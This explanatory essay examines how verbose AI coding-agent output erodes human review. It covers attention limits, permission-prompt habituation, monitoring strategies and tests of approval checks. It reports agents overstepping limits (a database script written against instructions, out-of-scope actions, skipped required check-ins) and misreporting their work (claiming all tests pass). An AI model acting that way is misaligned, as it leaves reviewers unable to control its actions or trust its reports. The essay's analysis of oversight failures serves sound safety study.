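# How long output from AI coding agents affects the people who check their work

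## What a coding agent prints and why people stop reading it

An AI coding agent is a system that plans a programming task, edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results with little step-by-step instruction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A developer types a request in ordinary English, the agent works on the developer's files, and a record of the work scrolls down the screen.

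Coding agents make mistakes, sometimes deleting files or exposing private data, and the usual safeguard is a person who reviews their work. The reviewer is often the developer who made the request, and sometimes a colleague who sees only the finished change. Review is difficult because agents produce so much output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users facing actions and outputs "generated faster than they can meaningfully review them".

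### One run, as it appears on screen

A run is one stretch of agent work on a task, from the instruction to the closing report. Its trace is the full record of the agent's text, its actions and their results. The run described here is invented, but it goes wrong in common ways. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. It found 16,118. The percentages in the next few paragraphs are shares of those episodes. They add up to more than 100 because one episode can involve several kinds of mistake.

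A developer at an online shop asks the agent to make expired discount codes stop working at checkout and to leave the database alone. "Expired" might mean midnight where the customer lives or midnight where the server is, and the developer has not thought about which. The agent will probably not ask. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns. In 27% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the agent interpreted the request in a plausible but wrong way, and in 44% of those the developer had left out something that mattered.

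The agent then starts to narrate its work, writing that it will look at the checkout code first and that the expiry check is probably in a file of coupon rules. This narration can be based on a misunderstanding of the project (12%). It can also fail to explain accurately why the agent did what it did, which Mitchell and colleagues list among the obstacles to oversight. Some of the reasoning never reaches the reviewer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected the logs of 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, found that both products encrypt the reasoning text.

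The tool calls come next. These are single actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a shell command. Our agent searches for the word "discount", opens four files, edits two of them and writes a small script that adds a column to a database table. The script breaks the developer's explicit instruction. Violations of a stated constraint are the most common complaint in the data (38%), and actions beyond the scope of the request add another 10%. Commands that fail because the agent typed them wrongly are rare (3%).

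Each call returns a result, such as file contents, search hits, or a test log. A result is normally a faithful copy of what a command printed, but it can still mislead. The test log in this run ends with 212 tests passed and 3 skipped, and the skipped tests are the ones that cover discount codes.

Before running the script, the agent shows a permission prompt, where the user approves or refuses one action. The prompt contains a short command that names the script. The line that changes the database is inside the script, which scrolled past some time ago.

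When the edits are done, the reviewer can open the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. In this run, the new check compares the expiry date with the server's clock, so a code expires some hours early for a customer in another time zone. Faulty code was involved in 18% of the episodes. The run ends with a report in which the agent writes that checkout now rejects expired codes and that all tests pass. In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work.

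These shares count only mistakes that developers noticed and complained about in the chat. Tang and colleagues' data are a decent guide to where errors occur in a run, but they don't measure how many errors developers missed.

### Long narration, many events, long code

Output is verbose when it is longer than the check requires, and three quite different things can make it so.

The familiar kind of long output is narration, such as a paragraph before every edit about what the agent plans to do, or a closing report that repeats the plan. It takes time to read and contains little that anyone needs to verify. Changing the agent's settings or instructions can shorten it without changing the agent's work.

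A run can also consist of many brief events. Baumann and colleagues logged 11.6 million events across roughly 229,000 user prompts, or about 50 per prompt. That count includes progress messages nobody would read one by one, but about nine events per prompt are tool calls, and more than 45% of those are shell commands. An interface can collapse or group these events, but the reader may then miss a script that alters the database.

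Long code is harder to deal with because it is the product, and no display setting can shorten it. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software issues, with the reference solutions. The agents' changes were consistently longer, even for systems that solved most of the tasks. Each extra line can contain a fault, and someone has to maintain it.

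### The reading budget

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. If an agent prints 30,000 words in a 40-minute run, reading them all at that rate takes 126 minutes (30,000 / 238). A reviewer who starts reading when the run starts and doesn't stop will have read about 9,500 words, or 32%, when it ends.

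The sums get worse when one person supervises several agents that each print at this rate.

| Agents at work | Words printed in 40 minutes | Minutes needed to read them | Share readable in the 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 126 | 32% |
| 2 | 60,000 | 252 | 16% |
| 3 | 90,000 | 378 | 11% |
| 5 | 150,000 | 630 | 6% |

Five agents produce ten and a half hours of reading in 40 minutes. A developer can end up in this position with fewer than five windows open. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that works on part of the job.

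The example's 30,000 words is a round number, but it is close to measurements from 2026. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) gives a median of 36,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, for runs by two models on programming benchmarks. At the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 27,000 words, or fewer if much of the text is code. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, agents produced 187 million output tokens in 2,783 hours of work. That is about 1,100 tokens or 840 words a minute, compared with 750 words a minute in the example. The rate includes hidden reasoning, which made up 41% of Codex's output, but leaves out tool results. With tool results counted, the record grew by roughly 1,750 tokens at each step, and 1% of requests took more than 86 steps. A run of that length would add about 150,000 tokens,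 so 30,000 words is probably low for a long run shown in full.

Most runs are short. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 38 seconds and two tool calls, and only one in a hundred took longer than 44 minutes. Baumann and colleagues found a median turn of about 20 seconds. In a run that short, the agent itself writes a few hundred words, which take a minute or two to read. The output that goes unread comes from the long runs, where the agent also has the most opportunity to go wrong.

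Brysbaert's figure of 238 words a minute is for connected prose, and it is also unclear how well it applies to agent output. Code, file paths and stack traces (the lists of function calls that a crashing program prints) surely take longer per word to understand. Skimming is faster, but it gives the reader less of the understanding that the check is meant to provide.

### How length lowers the chance of a catch

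A simple model connects the reading budget to the thing that matters, the catch rate, meaning the share of real errors that a reviewer stops:

chance of catching an error = chance the reviewer reads the passage × chance the reviewer notices the error × chance the reviewer acts on it

A reviewer must read the part of the output that contains an error before they can notice it, and must notice it before they can act on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reviewer reads 30% of the output, which is about what the budget allows for one 40-minute run. They notice 60% of the errors in what they read and act on 90% of those they notice. They would then act on 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.16 of all the errors, or about one in six.

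If the output doubles while the reading time stays the same, the share read drops from 30% to 15%, and 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.08. The reviewer catches half as many problems, despite being just as likely to notice a problem in what they read and to step in when they do. Skimming at double speed may not help much. If it keeps the share read at 30% but halves the chance of noticing a problem from 0.6 to 0.3, the product is again 0.08.

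The effect of extra text depends on whether it is narration or code. If it is narration, there is still one error to find, and the chance of missing it rises from 84% to 92%. If it is code, and twice the code contains two errors instead of one, the expected number of missed errors rises from 0.84 to 1.84.

The model assumes that errors are evenly spread and that the reviewer picks passages at random. A developer who knows that the database is the dangerous part will look there first and can do much better than 0.16. The model also leaves out that an error may show up twice, say in the diff and again in the test log. Two independent chances at 0.16 would give 0.30, but these are not independent, because a reviewer who has just read that all tests pass will look at the diff differently.

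There is some evidence that people can read an agent's code and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. Some of those who failed ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence that was on their screen. The tasks were single functions short enough to read in full, so the length of the output is unlikely to explain the misses.

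### Four ways attention fails

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offers four explanations for low numbers in that product. Participants in the original experiments watched clock hands, searched cluttered pictures, saw computer security warnings or supervised a simulated cockpit, and none of the experiments used a coding agent. The effects probably go in the same direction for agent traces, but their sizes may differ.

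The oldest finding is the vigilance decrement: people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. During the Second World War, trained and well-motivated British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines as a patrol went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, for two hours and report occasional irregular movements. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, puts the drop in detection at about 10% in the first half hour, with a slower decline after that. Later experiments found that at least half of the eventual loss occurs within 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35, so a 40-minute run is long enough for the full loss.

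The main meta-analysis, by See and colleagues (1995), covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. It compared sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, at the start and end of each watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The mean effect size (the drop divided by a measure of the spread in the scores) was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, which is a moderate to fairly large effect.

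Researchers still disagree about whether detections fall because sensitivity declines. Detections also fall if people become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal (a shift in criterion) or stop looking for a while (a lapse). Researchers can distinguish lost sensitivity from a shift in criterion by counting false alarms. An observer who has grown more cautious reports fewer real signals and fewer false alarms, while one who has lost sensitivity reports fewer real signals but no fewer false alarms. Many experiments produce almost no false alarms to begin with, and critics of the sensitivity account argue that this makes a shift in criterion look like lost sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) side with the critics in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. The three explanations correspond roughly to the three factors of the model: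 in a lapse, the reviewer doesn't read the passage; with lower sensitivity, the reviewer doesn't notice the error; and with a stricter criterion, the reviewer has a doubt but lets it pass.

Detection gets worse as neutral events arrive faster, and a coding agent can produce dozens of them in quick succession through harmless tool calls. Detection may also get worse when there is more to monitor. In a two-hour air traffic control experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men watched displays with 4, 8 or 16 targets, and only the group with 16 became slower over time. However, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view, and a line in a trace stays available to anyone who scrolls back. A decline in detection over time is therefore a greater concern for someone watching the run live than for someone reading the trace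 afterwards.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback reduced or eliminated the decline in performance. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even over short periods. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a steeper drop in a game where players hunted for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. One dangerous command among the 113 tool calls of a very long run is a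 rate of 0.9%. Some misses in such experiments happen because people have got used to answering "nothing there" and answer too fast. They catch these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last response, but a reviewer who has just approved a shell command often can't take the approval back.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that repeats many times without consequence. In 2015, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. They found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time the same warning appeared, then kept falling, although the people had not decided to ignore it. The obvious counterpart for agents is the permission prompt, and Mitchell and colleagues report that users already speak of "approval fatigue".

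Data on pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before they join the shared codebase, show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. This evidence is observational, and the higher approval rate doesn't establish that reviewers missed more problems. Some may have correctly learned which agents to trust, but the drop in line comments suggests reviewers were also looking less closely.

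People come to over-rely on an automated system, accepting its output even when it is wrong, because it is usually right. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, volunteers did two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it kept changing. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that such complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

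The study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to a test with coding agents. Of the 43 silent defects that participants missed and rated, they gave 34 (79%) a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made participants more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the agent's code had failed its tests, participants caught 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they caught 1 of 11, but only six people contributed to that figure, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Silent defects were also common in this study, at one task in three. If rarity matters as much here as it does in visual search, everyday catch rates could well be lower.

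### When checking costs more than it returns

Another possible explanation for missed errors, besides failures of attention, is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and check less when it takes more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Overreliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the effort it took to follow the AI's explanation, and the money at stake.

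In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the system had done well before. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that when output is cumbersome, people either put less effort into verifying it or spend longer verifying it than the task would have taken them. Participants in their own study found the trace of a web-browsing agent verbose and missed small errors in it.

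The account fits deliberate skipping well but fits the 79% less well, since someone who knowingly skips a check has little reason to feel sure of the result. Both things probably happen, and one interviewee said that when really busy they might not notice the lapse at all.

Length alone can determine whether a trace is worth reading, as an example with invented numbers shows. One run in twenty hides an error that would take ten hours to repair later, and a reviewer who reads everything notices and acts on it 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9, as in the model). Reading the whole trace then saves 0.05 × 600 × 0.54 = 16 minutes on average. Reading a 30,000-word trace takes 126 minutes, so a sensible person stops reading. If the same run had printed 3,000 words, with the error still visible among them, reading them would take 13 minutes, which is less than the 16 minutes saved.

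## Watching a run and deciding when to step in

A developer who won't read a whole trace can still check on the agent while it works and stop it when something seems wrong. Stopping early takes less work than correcting a mistake later, because the agent hasn't yet built on it. But the developer has to look at the right moment, and many check only occasionally.

### What developers do while an agent works

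*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week at work, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

The researchers, all at Microsoft, sorted what they heard into four forms of oversight. A priori control happens before the request, when a developer lists actions the agent must never take or writes a file of standing instructions. In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together and break the job into small pieces. In real-time monitoring, the developer follows the agent's log or reasoning during the run and pauses the agent if necessary. Post hoc review is everything after the run, such as reading the diff, running tests and asking the agent to fix things.

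Real-time monitoring was rare. Most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did glanced at it to see whether the agent's actions roughly matched its narration. Participants relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an abnormally long run or a conversation with many turns. One participant noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

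These signs take almost no effort to watch for, but they only reveal an agent that is stuck or wandering. In the discount-code example, the agent showed no sign of difficulty while writing its database script, so a developer going by run time would have had no reason to look.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that participants didn't need to watch runs because the tasks were small. Participants had already split the work into pieces during co-planning, so each run was quick and the result was fairly easy to check. This hypothesis is plausible, and if it is right, the finding may not carry over to long runs. Watching also had little benefit because steering an agent mid-run often failed. One developer had given up on redirecting the agent and would stop the run, rewrite the prompt and start again.

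Participants then had to judge work they hadn't watched, and they used four rules of thumb:

- They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. But agents do break explicit instructions, as Tang and colleagues found.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several added that this depends on the quality of the tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all passed the supplied tests.
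- They skimmed summaries, rationales and lists of functions for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but it is unlikely to reveal a comparison with the wrong clock.
- They trusted the agent in unfamiliar territory. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

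The researchers think developers need these rules because there is more output than they can check, which seems fair. But the rules can all fail on the same run. In the discount-code run, the plan could have left out the database, the tests passed, the summary read well, and a developer new to the payment system would have deferred to the agent.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, though on separate teams. The five outsiders described similar experiences, but the interviews can't establish how common it is to leave an agent unwatched. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a rather different result. In its survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

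Some of the difference may come from changes in agents and habits over the year, and some may come from the wording, which covers anything from steady reading to an occasional glance. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers on their own projects and found that the same person often does both. Participants insisted that "monitor" and "wait" were different, and switched between them during a run. One would read for a bit, do something else, then come back and stop the agent if the output looked badly wrong. Another watched YouTube during the run. So a developer can truthfully report watching the agent and still miss most of what it prints.

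Screen recordings don't fully show how much people read either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which used recordings of ten developers, warns that visible monitoring time can overstate attention because someone may leave a pane open while looking elsewhere.

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a moderator watched in person as four engineers used an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four put effort into the planning phase, and three read the conversation and the plan closely. Once Cline began printing its work, two looked away from the laptop, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

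If half of all engineers could answer the question about functions, four chosen at random would all get it wrong one time in 16. These four worked for one company and did one small task that the researchers had chosen, and the study had no comparison group of people who wrote the script themselves. A competent reviewer could also easily forget the number of functions. The study does show that attention can drop sharply during execution even in engineers who planned carefully, but four people are too few to establish how often this happens.

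### Less attention, or attention better aimed?

Usage logs avoid some of the problems of relying on memory and small samples. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive sessions with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

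Experienced users may have grown complacent about an agent that is usually right, or they may have stopped vetting each step so they can follow the run's overall direction. Anthropic, which sells the agent, favours the second explanation.

The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's interpretation, since people who have stopped watching are unlikely to interrupt more. But some of the rise could come from the switch to automatic approval. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while users who approve automatically have to interrupt it. If turns divide between the modes in the same way as sessions, the switch could explain the whole increase only if users interrupted 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9). That gap is very wide, so experienced users probably do interrupt more within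 each mode. They may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

However, the agent does much more per turn for skilled users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, gives the typical output for each level of expertise. Combining those figures with the interruption rates gives a rough estimate of how much output the agent produces between interruptions.

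| | Newer users or novices | Experienced users or experts |
|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 5% | 9% |
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Actions per interruption | 100 | 133 |
| Words per interruption | 12,000 | 36,000 |

The table groups interruption rates by how many sessions a user has had, but output figures by apparent expertise at the task. If users with more sessions are similar to those with more expertise, experienced users interrupt more often per turn than new users but only a third as often per word of output. They might be reading a smaller share of the output, or they might give clearer instructions and have less to correct.

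The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. I would not read much into that number without knowing how many turns needed interrupting. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and most turns may have been fine.

People who watch a run seem to step in mainly to correct its direction. In Anthropic's sample, they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A run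 takes minutes to go in the wrong direction, which leaves time to react, but a command that deletes a table can finish before anyone can stop it.

Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This does not establish that less intervention did no harm, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a task with an error that both the user and Claude overlooked would count as a success.

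The logs suggest that experienced users still look at the output. They probably look at a smaller share of it and are better at noticing when a run is going in the wrong direction. Whether they catch a larger share of errors is unknown, because the logs record interruptions but not the errors that didn't lead to one.

### Watching throughout, watching the risky parts, or waiting for a call

Continuous watching lets a developer notice problems as early as possible, but it takes their full attention, and on a long run they become more likely to miss things as time passes (the vigilance decrement). It makes sense for a short stretch of work where a mistake would have serious consequences.

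Developers who watch only the risky stretches of a run are more likely to notice a dangerous command, because such commands are less rare there. Suppose a run of 113 tool calls contains one dangerous command, and it is among the ten calls that touch the database. If the developer watches only those ten, the rate of dangerous commands rises from 0.9% to 10%. But the developer has to know in advance where the danger is, which is easy when the risk is a database change and much harder when it is the agent misunderstanding the word "expired".

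With milestone check-ins, the agent stops at agreed points and the developer can do something else in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Should Users Check?* with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with extra checks along the way. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

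Almost all of the time saved came from runs with early errors. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error was near the start and by 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was near the end.

Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoints with a model that balances the time a check takes against the work an unnoticed error would spoil. They assumed that once a step goes wrong, all the later ones are wrong too, so the user has to find the first bad step, correct it and wait while the agent redoes everything from there. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected time.

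A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the result depends on. Suppose a run has 12 steps of three minutes each, and each step has a 95% chance of being right if the ones before it were. A step is spoiled if it or any earlier step has gone wrong, so the probability that step *k* is spoiled is 1 − 0.95^*k*. Summed over the 12 steps, this gives an average of 3.3 spoiled steps when the only check is at the end. With another check after step 6, the average is 1.9. The extra check saves about 1.3 steps, or four minutes of agent time, so on time alone it is worthwhile if it takes less than that. If each step is 99% reliable, the saving drops to about one minute.

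These results may not carry over to coding, because the tasks in the experiment lasted about four minutes and none involved code. The model also relies on the assumption that a person who checks will see the error, but in the researchers' preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The experiment is decent evidence that milestones save time, but it did not test whether they help people catch more errors.

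### How Hedwig decides when to ask

An agent that checks in at fixed milestones treats familiar and unfamiliar edits alike. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe in *Hedwig* a coding agent that learns when to involve the developer. They first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

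Hedwig evaluates each proposed action in two stages. It first applies hard constraints, such as a rule against writing to the production settings, which the program enforces regardless of the language model's output. A statistical classifier then scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the demonstration, Hedwig silently allowed actions that scored above 0.90, allowed those between 0.20 and 0.90 but flagged them for inspection after the run, and stopped to ask about those below 0.20.

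Every decision by the developer adjusts the classifier. Three refusals on one file make Hedwig more likely to ask about similar changes, and five approvals on another make it less likely. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as the program's public interface, without resetting the rest.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another language model labeled four of the operations as requiring a check-in. Hedwig checked in six times, including at all four of those operations, while Claude Code checked in only at two of the four. For an invented permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still checked in four times and Claude Code never did.

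This was one run per condition, with no human users, so it mostly illustrates the mechanism. Because Hedwig learns from approvals, it could treat those a developer gives out of habit as a sign of trust and ask even less. It also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help, but nobody has tested that with real people. Its classifier also uses the model's own confidence, and in simulations with three types of developer it came to give this more weight each time. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed complained that the agent sounded very confident even when it was wrong about its reasons.

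In the comparison, Claude Code skipped two check-ins that its instructions explicitly required, so a written request to "ask me first" is weaker than a setting that blocks the action. The most dependable milestone is the end of a run. A developer who asks for only the first part of a job doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow an instruction to pause, because the run ends there.

### Choosing how to supervise a run

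No experiment has compared all three approaches on real coding work. The following procedure is a judgement based on the evidence above.

1. Before starting, list the actions that you couldn't undo, such as changing a live database, deploying or deleting files. Block them or require approval for them, however closely you intend to watch. In the discount-code example, this would mean blocking database changes altogether.
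2. If the task is small and easy to reverse, let it run and review the result. There is little to gain from watching a 45-second turn.
3. For a longer task, end the first run before any edits. Have the agent state how it interprets the request and which files it expects to change. This is the cheapest moment to discover that "expired" has two meanings.
4. Watch the first few edits, then leave. Place the next milestone where you would be willing to throw away everything since the last one, and put an extra one before any critical code.
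5. At each milestone, look at the changed files and the test results, including skipped tests, and compare them with the request. The agent's plan is not evidence of what it did.
6. Set a time limit, and look in if the run exceeds it. This will catch an agent that is stuck, but a run that finishes on time may still be wrong.
7. If the agent has misunderstood the task, stop it, correct the instructions and start again from the last good milestone. Save mid-run corrections for small omissions.

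Running several agents affects the decision about when to step in, because one person has to divide their attention among all the agents' milestones. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly worked this way, most often with three sessions at once. The developers lost track of which session was doing what, and missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer.

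The researchers built a planning tool and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and tested both with 16 developers. Participants completed coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard can therefore help developers find the agent that needs an answer, but they still have to work out whether its code is right.

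The time needed for checks limits how many agents a developer can supervise. If each agent reaches a milestone every 20 minutes and a proper check takes six, checking three agents takes 18 of those 20 minutes. A fourth would bring the total to 24, and the developer would have to skip checks, rush them or leave agents waiting. Switching between tasks also takes time, so two may be the realistic number. Only one agent should be doing risky work at a time, and it makes sense not to start another agent while a finished milestone is waiting for a check.

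## Answering permission requests

A permission prompt pauses the agent before it runs a command and waits for an answer, so a developer who isn't watching the run can still stop a dangerous command. The developer does have to read the prompt and understand the command in it.

### What a prompt asks and how often it appears

According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. To answer well, the user has to know what the command will do and whether that falls within what they asked Codex to do.

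The prompt often helps little with either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes most prompts in production systems as a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without being able to tell from the prompt what it would do, which could easily happen with the script in the discount-code run. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval, which lets actions run without a prompt.

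How often prompts appear depends on the settings. Under Claude Code's original default, every file write and shell command needed approval, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Baumann and colleagues' logs contain about four shell commands per request, and each would need its own prompt unless the user had written a rule allowing it. "Every 10 seconds I have to click something", one developer told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

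Many users now see far fewer permission requests. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex, Auto-review, and reports that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among careful code reviewers (61%) than among everyone else (67%).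 Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people read the prompts, since developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%).

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

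The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were rejected by both and 110 were allowed by both.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
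| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937) and 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If either a tester or the check could stop a command, the total stopped would rise from 937 to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of about half a percentage point over the check alone. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the check's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to catch too, which makes a person less useful as a backup.

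If the check only flagged commands and left the decision to people, and they answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands, and the combined catch rate would fall to 13%. This is a worst case, because people would probably give more attention to a rare prompt with a warning than to another routine one.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 54% of the seven, so seeing fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. The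 prompts described each action neutrally, and an explicit warning might have worked better.

### How far the 13.6% carries over

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

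Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened.

The testers may not have cared. The code wasn't theirs, and a destructive command in a test environment would not have harmed them. A developer with a live database has much more to lose and may read more carefully. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary work than the test's one per session, which should make them easier to miss. Some of these differences would raise the catch rate and others would lower it, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

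Yan's 60% figure also suggests that conditions matter a great deal. Those participants saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. The groups and tasks also differed, so the gap between 60% and 13.6% can't be attributed to any one difference.

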